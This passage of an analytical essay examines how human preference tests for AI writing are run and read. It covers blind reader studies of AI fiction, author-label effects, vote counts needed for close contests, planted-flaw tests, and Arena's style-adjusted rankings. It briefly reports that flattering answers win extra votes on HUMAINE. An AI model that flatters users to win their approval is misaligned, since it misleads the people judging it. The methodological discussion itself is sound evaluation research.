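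The researchers write that agreement among MFA-trained readers increased after fine-tuning. The printed kappa for quality did rise, to 0.67, but the one for style fell from 0.58 to 0.54. The two later figures may have been swapped, since both kappas would have increased if 0.67 were for style and 0.54 for quality.

### How secure the trained readers' preference is

The trained readers' 58% win rate for fine-tuned text is the most important figure in the table for a claim about beating experts, and also the least certain. It comes from 270 votes, three on each of 90 pairs. The published confidence interval, converted into win rates, is about 52% to 63%. The main analysis accounts for the habits of individual readers but not for agreement between readers of the same pair. When three readers agree because one excerpt is plainly better, their votes provide less information about AI excerpts in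 general than three votes on three different pairs would.

A standard rough correction divides the number of votes by 1 + (*m* − 1) × kappa, where *m* is the number of readers per pair:

270 / (1 + 2 × 0.67) ≈ 115

With the equivalent of 115 independent votes, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the interval runs from 49% to 67% and just includes an even split. Using a kappa of 0.54 barely changes this. We can be confident that the trained readers stopped strongly preferring the human excerpts once the models were fine-tuned, but much less confident that they came to prefer the AI ones.

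The evidence for the general readers' preference is stronger. The fine-tuned excerpt won more than half the quality votes for 28 of the 30 authors. If it had an even chance of winning for each author, it would win for 28 or more less than once in two million tries. These totals combine both groups of readers, but general readers cast seven times as many votes as MFA-trained readers, so the totals mostly reflect general readers' preferences.

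### What remains untested

Chakrabarty and colleagues showed that general readers prefer a fine-tuned model's short imitations of well-known authors to imitations by talented early-career writers. This doesn't establish that the model writes better than "any human writer", even for 450-word excerpts.

The results pool the human writers, so a model can win 58% of its contests overall and still lose regularly to the best two or three of 28 people. To test whether the model also beats the best human writing, judges could first choose the best of the three human excerpts for each author, and new readers could then compare only that excerpt with the model's. Using new readers matters because the judges would probably choose some excerpts by luck.

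The quality comparison also left out the original passages by the authors the models imitated. Readers saw Han Kang's own passage when they judged style, but weren't asked whether it was better written than the AI version. The researchers already had the originals, so adding them would have been easy, although some readers might have recognised a famous book. The New York Times quiz did include published writing, and 54% of its more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this result as support for their own. The large number of votes makes the percentage very precise for those passages, but doesn't show that it would hold for literature in general.

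The three models are also old now, and newer ones may do better when they have only a brief to work from. *Confidence without consensus?* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on medical writing. Each model wrote an abstract for each of 15 published urology studies, and eight urologists read these 45 abstracts and the 15 originals without knowing who had written them. They identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts as AI, but they also mistook 37.6% of the human ones for AI. They identified only 40.0% of Claude's abstracts as AI, hardly more than the share of human abstracts they misjudged.

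That test controls content even more tightly than a literary brief does, because all four abstracts report the same data. But readers can fail to recognise a machine's text without preferring it, and an abstract's set form leaves little room for voice. We therefore can't infer from the urologists' results how MFA-trained readers would vote on fiction by the same models.

### What readers are told about authorship

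Readers can sometimes recognise machine writing even when the author's name is hidden. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts in the MFA experiment and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted excerpt, the less often MFA-trained readers chose it, but general readers didn't show this pattern. The trained readers may have been prejudiced against machine writing, as the experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study may have been, or they may equally have disliked the clichés that made it recognisable, which would be a fair judgment of the prose.

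A tester can measure prejudice by varying the stated author independently of the real one. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University did this in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader that the story was by a person or by an AI system, and for some readers this was false.

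Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also rated stories as better and more absorbing when they believed a person had written them, which raised the ratings of ChatGPT's stories by a further 3%. AI stories labelled as human-written received the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). If the two effects add up, ChatGPT's stories would still have been rated about 3% higher for quality with honest labels.

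In two further experiments, about 900 other people read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. If random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, the 39% result suggests a systematic mistake, perhaps because readers assumed a human had written the better story. People who reported more expertise with AI guessed more accurately, but those who reported expertise in fiction did not.

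The main experiment had plenty of readers but only six stories. Suppose ChatGPT and the human authors were equally good, and the six stories simply differed in appeal. Six stories can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every ChatGPT story had beaten every human one, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. Another 10,000 readers would measure the appeal of these six stories more precisely, but wouldn't show how other stories would compare. To support a claim about ChatGPT's stories in general, a tester would do better to use 60 stories with fewer readers for each. Lawrence's eight stories have the same weakness.

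The evidence for the label effect is stronger, because it compares readers of the same story who believed different things about its author, so differences in appeal between stories can't explain it. Other experiments have found it too. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes a 2024 study in which Chu and Sixiao Liu switched the labels on human and ChatGPT versions of the same stories. Readers responded worse to whatever they believed was AI work, even when a person had written it. Chu said at the time that AI was still worse than people at writing engaging stories. The Villanova readers found ChatGPT's stories more engaging, but the two studies used different readers and different stories.

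*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research that found the prejudice very persistent. According to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (University of Michigan, 2026), which appears to cover the same research, readers judged identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable if they thought AI had helped to write it.

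People don't necessarily act on this dislike. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment in which most participants put as much time and money into a story labelled as AI-generated as into one labelled as human. Low ratings for a labelled story therefore may not reliably predict whether people would read it or pay for it.

Whether to hide the author depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is that readers prefer the system's words, the tester should hide the author and afterwards ask readers who they thought wrote each text. Anyone claiming that people will choose an AI novel in a bookshop needs a test that shows the true byline, because buyers normally see a byline. Chakrabarty and colleagues say their experiment can't show whether the preferences they found would hold if readers knew who wrote each text, since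 every comparison was blind.

### Expectations about the system

Readers who know a model wrote a text may also have heard how good that model is supposed to be. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such expectations on 162 people who each used one of six GPT or Claude models. Before starting, each person saw a page introducing a model from the same family. The page described the model they would actually use for a third of them, a better one for another third, and a worse one for the rest. Everyone then worked with their model on an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms.

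Before they began, people who expected a better model than they would get rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for people who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 scored against a rubric, depended on which model people used and not on how it was described to them. How much their impressions changed depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The quality of their work did not predict the change.

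Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model, and they extend this conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards. Their experiment supports the conclusion for people who know, or think they know, which model they are using, but it didn't test blind votes. The participants were also rating a tool they had worked with, and readers who only judge a finished story may be easier or harder to sway.

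Even so, a tester would be wise to keep the developer's description of the system from readers. When Sam Altman published his company's metafiction, readers knew which company had made it and that the model was new. To find out how much that affected their opinions, a tester could give the same story to three groups, telling one that an unreleased model wrote it, another that an old model did, and the third nothing.

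## Telling equal quality from differences readers miss

Suppose a developer compares its system's stories with those of the best short-story writer it can find, and readers choose the system's stories half the time. The two sets of stories may be equally good, but readers would also split evenly if half of them loved the system's style and the other half disliked it, or if one set were better in a way that none of them noticed.

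A test is saturated when its comparisons no longer separate the texts or models in it. Anyone who claims that these still differ in quality in ways readers miss has to rule out more ordinary explanations first, the simplest being that too few people voted.

### How many judgments a close contest needs

The preference margin, written δ, is how far a win rate lies from 50%, so a text that wins 60% of its comparisons has a margin of 0.10. If *n* readers vote independently, the win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√*n* from chance alone. By the usual 5% rule, a result counts as a preference only if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For a 90% chance of a result that far out, the true margin has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger, or 3.24 in all. Setting δ = 3.24 × 0.5/√*n* and solving for *n* gives

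*n* ≈ 2.63 / δ²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 260 |
| 55% | 1,050 |
| 52% | 6,600 |
| 51% | 26,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. Comparing 26,000 pairs of 3,000-word stories means reading 156 million words, which takes roughly 10,000 hours. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained readers cast 270 votes on fine-tuned excerpts, which was about enough to detect a 60% win rate, and only if every vote was independent.

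Lee (2026) applied the formula to existing datasets in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* One came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. Of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, six had win rates within ten points of 50%. The typical margin among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 votes to detect, slightly more than Arena usually collected for a pair. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, three of 15 pairs were that close, and a typical one needed 1,878 votes. Lee found the same problem outside prose. Win rates were within ten points of 50% in 14% of comparisons between generated images and 41% of comparisons between models writing code, even though the code raters could run the programs.

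Lee overstates the case in the abstract by saying that most comparisons have small margins. The median well-sampled Arena pair had a margin of 32 points, which 26 votes would be enough to detect. The shortage of votes affects close contests, but a contest between the best system and the best human writer may well be close.

Leading models are closely matched in head-to-head votes. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) note that only 50 Elo points separated the top 50 models on Arena in May 2026. They give the first model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, but the Elo formula in their paper gives 57%. If the 50 models were evenly spaced, each would beat the next in about 50.15% of votes, and it would take more than a million votes to show that difference.

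A test that fails to find a difference is weak evidence that two texts are equally good. To show that they are nearly equal, a tester has to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough votes to show that the true difference is smaller. *TextSeal* (2026) describes such a test for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that a program can detect. Annotators compared text with and without the watermark, and the two versions' shares of the vote differed by 0.38 percentage points.

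If two texts are equal, it takes about 6,800 votes to have a 90% chance of showing that neither wins more than 52% of the time, roughly as many as it takes to detect a 52% win rate. The watermark also shows that a program can detect a difference between texts that barely affects readers' votes, though this difference isn't one of quality.

Ties can help explain an even split. If the test allows ties, readers who see no difference should call them often, while readers with strong but opposite tastes should rarely do so. In Lee's Arena data, the median tie rate was 11.4% for all well-sampled pairs and 21.1% for the close ones. This suggests that some voters in close contests couldn't tell the answers apart, but it doesn't show why the others chose as they did.

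### Asking the same readers twice

A tester can find out from the same repeated pairs that measure carelessness. Suppose half the readers choose story A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, so that the whole pool splits evenly. A reader who chooses A with probability *p* gives the same answer twice with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Both kinds of reader repeat their judgment 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). Readers who are guessing do so 50% of the time. About 80 repeats, each from a different reader, would usually be enough to tell 68% from 50%.

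A contest over many pairs of stories can also end in a tie because the system wrote the better story in half of the pairs and the worse one in the rest. Readers would then agree with each other about which story in each pair is better, and would make the same choice if they judged the pair again.

| Cause of the even split | Same reader, asked twice | Two different readers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 50% |
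| Half the readers choose A 80% of the time, half 20% | 68% | 50% |
| Each side has the better story in half the pairs, and every reader picks it 80% of the time | 68% | 68% |

Readers can distort these rates by remembering their earlier answers or habitually picking the first text. If every reader is guessing, the repeat test can't show whether the stories are equally good or differ in a way nobody noticed.

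Researchers rarely ask the same annotator to judge the same item twice. According to a count cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, reported how consistent an annotator's repeated judgments were.

One recent exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users. Participants compared two replies to a question of their own, one of which drew on their personal details. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They preferred it again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but 59% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better", which is hard to tell from guessing. Someone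 guessing at random might score below 50%, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, and the researchers counted that as a change. The sample is very small, and people judging replies about their own lives may be more or less consistent than people judging fiction.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two texts were. Some pairs contained the same text twice, and raters gave these the top score in 46 of 48 cases. Identical pairs would also be a useful check in a preference test. If readers had to choose between the two texts, their choices would show how that pool of readers guesses, including any habit of picking the first text.

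Without repeated judgments, voters can appear to have opposed tastes when they may not. Moondra and colleagues examined about 89,000 decisive Arena votes and found that 72% cancelled out (their abstract says nearly two-thirds), meaning that for each such vote somebody else had voted the other way on the same two models. Voters who all leaned the same way could produce the same figure. If each chose the better model 64% of the time, 36 votes in 100 would go to the other model and cancel 36 votes for the better one, for a total of 72%.

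Moondra and colleagues' better evidence comes from sorting the votes by language. Rankings for a single language or language family separated the models far more sharply than the global ranking did, and more sharply than rankings from random groups of votes. Some of this separation may come from overfitting, because they fitted rankings to as few as 50 votes and then tested them on those same votes. The rest need not reflect differences in taste, since a model may write better German than Arabic. They acknowledge that they can't separate differences between voters from inconsistency within each voter, because the data don't identify who voted.

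If tastes conflict, a single ranking can serve a large minority badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example in which 40% of people dislike every model at the top.

### Planted flaws

When readers seem to be guessing, the tester needs to know how large a difference they could have noticed. The tester can screen raters by asking them to compare an admired story with a damaged copy, and can vary the amount of damage to measure how small a difference they notice.

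Suppose a tester makes four worse versions of a story by replacing one, two, four or eight good sentences with clichés. Readers compare each version with the original without knowing which is which. The tester decides in advance to count a difference as detected if readers choose the original at least 60% of the time, and needs about 260 comparisons for each version. If readers choose the original 51%, 53%, 61% and 78% of the time, the smallest change they detect is four clichés. If the same readers later split evenly between the original and the system's story, the system's story is probably not worse in any way as noticeable as four clichés.

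Raters can detect some kinds of flaw much more easily than others. *What is Good?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model scored prose by Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Gabriel García Márquez and others after it had been damaged in several ways. Spoiling the structure lowered the score by 2.78 points on average and making the voice generic lowered it by 2.34, but simplifying the vocabulary lowered it by only 0.41. The model's scores for the same text typically varied by about 0.33 from one run to the next, so the change in vocabulary could easily fail to show up in a single score. The effects also differed by author, with Woolf's scores falling most when her prose lost its voice and Fitzgerald's when his lost its rhythm.

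The loss for vocabulary may be small because the model barely detects changes in vocabulary, or because simpler words did the passages little harm. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by using flaws that nobody would defend. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), a paper on plot holes, gives the example of a character whose blonde hair later turns black without explanation. Such errors are easy to plant and count, but a reader who catches them all may still be a poor judge of dialogue.

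Food scientists use a similar method. In *Consumer Rejection Threshold of Mung Bean Protein Hydrolysate*, people compared plain drinks with drinks containing rising doses of a bitter protein. The researchers defined the threshold as the dose at which 58% preferred the plain drink. In water, about 80% preferred the plain drink even at the weakest dose, so finding the threshold would have required weaker doses. In sweetened tea, the share preferring the plain drink never rose much above 85%, compared with about 95% in water, because the sugar masked the bitterness. Fluent prose may hide flaws in the same way, so testers should plant flaws in text as polished as the system's.

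Even experts can miss major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* recounts a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine errors in each paper. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, which appears to describe the same study, adds that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found at most one. The reviewers were looking for scientific mistakes in a single text, which is harder than comparing a damaged text with an intact one. Still, if specialists overlook two-thirds of the major errors in a paper, an even vote from a panel of doctors on the hospital's leaflet is weak evidence that both versions are accurate.

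In all these tests, the tester takes an admired story and makes it worse, so the tests measure how well readers can tell differences in quality only up to the level of the best text available. To measure how readers respond to improvements on that text, the tester would need a story already known to be better, and whether the system has written one is what is disputed.

We also can't assume that readers who notice when writing gets worse would notice when it improves by the same amount. A club chess player sees at once that a grandmaster has left a queen undefended, but usually can't tell which of two sound moves a much stronger engine would prefer.

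Testers can get some indirect evidence by using weaker readers. They could give novices pairs of stories on which experienced readers reliably agree, say by 80% to 20%. If the novices split evenly, that would show that an even split can hide a difference that better readers perceive. It would then be more plausible that experienced readers also miss differences at higher levels of quality, but this wouldn't show that they had missed one when judging any particular system's story.

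### Experts comparing close systems

Experts tend to disagree more when the systems they compare are closer in quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, to rank long research reports written by six AI systems. The experts spent 45 to 50 minutes reading each set of three reports. Two experts agreed 73.1% of the time when comparing the best system with the worst, but only 55.3% of the time when comparing the two best.

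That is what one would expect, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The study had 600 pairwise judgments, or about 40 for each of the 15 pairings of six systems if they were spread evenly. With groups that small, an 18-point gap between two pairings could be due to chance. Agreement across all six systems was also only 55.0%, no higher than for the two best, even though some of the six differed greatly in quality.

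Ties account for much of the disagreement between experts. If one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner, Hwang and colleagues counted it as disagreement. They write that giving half credit for such cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners only about 17% of the time, and more often one saw a difference that the other did not.

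The experts who did see a difference didn't all judge by the same standards. One expert's rankings followed relevance and completeness most closely, while another put more weight on whether the citations supported the claims. Such priorities are more likely to decide the outcome when systems are close in quality, so an even vote among experts can reflect both opposed standards and differences that some of them missed.

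### HUMAINE and the limit on predicting choices

If a difference between two texts decides how readers vote, somebody who measures the right features should be able to predict the votes. Prolific, whose website supplied general readers for the experiment with MFA writers, has tried this on a large scale. In its HUMAINE project, people talk to two anonymous models about whatever matters to them. They then compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, and choose an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models by 23,707 people in Britain and the United States, up to June 2026.

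The researchers measured everything they could about each conversation, including its length, its structure, how much the model hedged or flattered, and another language model's rating of the model's performance. Using these features, they predicted the winner 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tuning the method changed the result by at most half a percentage point. A predictor based on sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, was right about 59% of the time.

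They then made three more serious attempts. They had a language model compare the two conversations and pick the winner, and also gave it the voter's reasoning from earlier comparisons, which changed accuracy by about a point. They tried sorting voters into hidden groups with different preferences, which didn't help. Finally, they showed a model some of the choices, asked it to explain them, and turned its explanations into new features, which were scored without revealing the winner. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points, and the explanations had sounded convincing only because the model already knew the answers.

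The failure to find hidden groups is weak evidence against opposed tastes, because only about 9,700 participants made two or more comparisons and most people therefore gave almost no information about their taste. Prolific says that people who pick a winner mostly agree on which answer was stronger, but each person judged their own conversations, so no two of them compared the same pair of texts.

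Prolific leaves open whether the remaining 34% is a real signal that the researchers haven't found or inconsistency in people's choices, and says it has not yet run the repeat test that would tell these apart. If 66% is the best any predictor can do, people who are equally unsure about every pair would repeat their own choices about 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²), and people who are certain about some pairs and guess on the rest would repeat them 66% of the time. A repeat rate above 66% would mean that the predictors are missing something. The rate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is slightly higher, at 68%, but with 75 repeats it could easily be several points off.

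The company also points out that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in people's five ratings, and thinks the match with 66% is probably no coincidence. But it may well be a coincidence, because the two percentages aren't on the same scale. Random guessing gets 50% of votes right but explains none of the variation.

Some features affected the votes. The table gives the effect of being one standard deviation ahead of the opponent on each feature. Prolific's odds ratios multiply the odds of winning, so a ratio of 1.28 turns even odds into 1.28 to 1, or a 56% chance of winning.

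| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes | Odds ratio, allowing for model strength | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Longer answers did slightly worse. Flattery helped, but more than half of its apparent effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for each model's general strength. Substance helped most. More effective answers that were neither longer nor more flattering had about 2.5 times as many wins as less effective answers that were longer or more flattering. A language model scored both substance and flattery, so these results depend on how well it recognises them.

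*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova et al., 2026), an earlier paper from the project, reports that participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but on the overall winner only 10% of the time. Participants may have had little evidence for judging trust, ethics and safety, since a short chat often gives a model no occasion to behave badly. A tie on trust therefore doesn't show that two models are equally trustworthy.

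HUMAINE covers general conversation, and its results may not carry over to stories or essays, where readers have no personal problem to solve and can't ask the author a follow-up question. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the finding that software can't predict a third of people's choices, because it sells access to human raters. It advertises its "diverse, representative pool of verified participants" on its page *HUMAINE*. However, the report does describe its failed experiments in some detail.

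The share of contests decided by surface features also rose over time, from 6.6% towards 9%, while the lead of substantive wins over surface wins shrank from about ten percentage points in mid-2025 to about six in 2026. Newer models don't flatter more than older ones, so Prolific attributes the change to models becoming more alike in substance, which leaves more contests close enough for flattery or length to settle. If so, two systems equal in substance won't necessarily split the vote evenly, because the more flattering one will tend to win.

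## Separating style from substance in readers' votes

If flattery or length can decide votes between two otherwise equal models, a ranking built from those votes reflects both what readers think of the content and how they respond to its presentation. Since 2024, the voting site Arena (originally Chatbot Arena, later LMArena) has tried to separate the two statistically. The method makes sense for many factual answers, but in fiction it can remove part of what the tester wants to measure.

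### From votes to ratings

Arena reveals the two models' names after each vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before that point count towards the rankings.

A model's overall share of wins would be a poor measure of its strength, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests that gives each competitor a single strength, written β. The probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

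P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.41 gives 60% and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Multiplying a gap by about 174 converts it to Elo points. A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable.

The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the two gaps in strength add up to 0.81, so A should beat C 69% of the time. This assumes that strength is a single quantity and that all voters respond to it in the same way. If their tastes conflict, A may lose to C more often than it wins.

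In Arena's (2026) creative-writing ranking of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,518 each. Fable's seven-point lead over Opus and Carbon corresponds to a win rate of 51%, which takes about 26,000 direct comparisons to detect reliably.

All 425 competitors in that ranking are models. The formula could also rate a novelist, but visitors expect an answer to their own prompt within seconds, which no novelist can supply. First place on Arena is therefore evidence that a model beats other models, but it doesn't show how the model would do against the best human writers.

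### Adding style to the formula

LMSYS, the research group that ran the site in 2024, introduced the adjustment that August. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes four measured differences between the two answers: their length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference, *z*, gets a weight, γ, and the weighted differences join the strength gap inside the formula:

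P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

The researchers estimate the weights and the strengths together from the votes. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. They treat the other three features the same way, then rescale all four so that their weights are comparable.

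Suppose models X and Y are equally strong, but X writes longer answers with more formatting, and the weighted style differences add up to 0.25. The strength gap is zero, so

P(X beats Y) = σ(0 + 0.25) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.56

X wins 56% of the votes. Fitting that result without the style terms requires rating X 43 points above Y, but adding the terms gives the two models the same rating.

The votes can separate style from strength because style varies from one answer to the next. When X writes the shorter, plainer answer, the style term might be −0.25, and X then wins only 44% of the time. A stronger model would win more often. If X's answers were always longer than Y's by the same proportion, the votes between them couldn't separate the effect of length from strength, and X's rating would depend on how much length had mattered in other models' contests.

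LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One rescaled unit of extra length therefore has almost exactly the effect in the example, and the other features matter far less. When the researchers left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists, so the weight for lists then included some of the effect of length.

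Voters' apparent preference for longer answers may partly be a preference for some quality that nobody measured. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and better. If voters choose it because it is better, the adjustment wrongly counts some of that quality as style. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials, which could settle the matter by changing only length or formatting.

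### How the rankings moved

| Model | All prompts, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

These ranks are from 2024, when models shared a rank if they were too close to separate. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, which had ranked level with much larger ones, fell sharply. Claude 3 Opus rose, mostly because of formatting. Adjusting for length alone moved it only to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. Llama 3.1 405B's overall rank didn't change, although LMSYS writes that it rose substantially.

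When LMSYS introduced the new ranking, it said that Claude's low position had conflicted with people's informal experience. The adjusted order fits that experience better, but this is weak evidence that it is more accurate. To check its accuracy, researchers would need a separate measure of substance, such as how often each model's factual answers were correct.

Voters on a second site favored longer answers even more clearly. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the delay as a sign of careful thought, though slower models may instead have written better answers. After Scale AI adjusted the rankings for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first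 place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

In Prolific's HUMAINE project, by contrast, longer answers did slightly worse. The effect of length evidently depends on the users, the models or the task, so a tester shouldn't apply one site's weight to another site's votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a similar problem within a single site. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and went back to the plain Bradley-Terry formula for its search ranking.

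### Tone

By 2025, models on Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added each answer's emoji count and tone to the formula. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and was told to ignore how cheerful or gloomy the subject was.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these raw figures also reflect the cheerful models' other strengths. Once the formula also included length, formatting and model strength, the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.029, about an eighth of the weight for length, and emojis had almost no effect. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick still fell after the adjustment, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

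Surprisingly, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted. A good insult is what the user asked for, so it would be odd to treat its harshness as a distraction from the substance.

Arena still publishes style-adjusted rankings. Its exception for search implies that adjustment was already the default for ordinary chat. It has also released the code behind its rankings, including the style-adjusted version, so other researchers can try different features on its public votes.

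### When style is part of the quality

Some adjustments correct only for things no reader could value, such as which side of the screen an answer appears on. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias.

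Formatting in a factual answer is usually worth adjusting for too. Suppose two models state the maximum safe dose of a drug, and the wrong answer wins because it has bold headings and a tidy list. Someone who wants to know which model gives better information should adjust for the formatting, and the voters would probably agree if they learned what had swayed them. But in the hospital's leaflet, a heading such as "What your result means" may help a frightened patient find the one-in-eleven figure, and adjusting for headings would then penalize the leaflet for being clear.

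In a story, the same procedure can discount what makes the writing good. Suppose two writers describe the same events equally accurately, but one has a better sense of rhythm and knows when to follow three long sentences with a short one. Readers choose that writer's scenes 56% of the time. If a tester adds a measure of rhythm to the formula, the two writers may come out equally strong, because the adjustment correctly attributes the readers' preference to rhythm and then excludes rhythm from the writers' scores.

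The mathematics doesn't limit what a tester can count as style. LMSYS says that style features can be arbitrarily complex, and that a model could even extract them automatically. A tester could add imagery, word choice, dialogue and pacing. Eventually the style terms would account for almost everything readers liked about the prose, and the remaining "strength" would measure only what the tester had failed to describe.

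Arena's adjustment for length and formatting is much milder, and stories rarely contain headers or lists, so length is the harder problem. A 1,500-word story may beat a 500-word one because padding looks impressive or because it has room for a proper ending, and the formula treats both reasons alike. Setting the length in the brief, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with their 450-word limit, is better because it leaves little to adjust for. With factual answers, a tester can also strip the formatting from both texts and ask new readers to vote. Removing the rhythm from a story would mean rewriting it, which is a good sign that rhythm is part of the story's substance.

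A rating adjusted for style only estimates which text readers would choose if the texts matched in length and formatting, so a claim about which text they actually preferred needs the raw votes. A developer could reasonably publish both figures, but shouldn't pick one after seeing which is higher.

Another reason Arena's creative-writing ranking is a rough guide to fiction is that a model could rise in it by being good at other tasks, such as writing sarcastic emails. The category includes jokes, philosophical questions and explanations of memes as well as stories and poems, according to Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*. A language model decides which prompts belong in it. When Arena tested the original classifier in 2024 against labels from another model, a third of the prompts it had classified as creative writing didn't qualify.

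### Choosing the variant that voters like

Developers can also adapt their models to voters' tastes. In April 2025, after questions about Llama 4's high score, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental entry was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version fell when Chen and colleagues adjusted for tone. The ordinary Llama 4 Maverick was 237th in Arena's creative-writing ranking of November 2026, although by then it was also an old model.

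*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena comparisons and 243 models. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Developers could see how each variant scored, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished.

Selecting the highest-scoring of several variants raises the reported score partly through luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be, on average, about 20 points above the true value.

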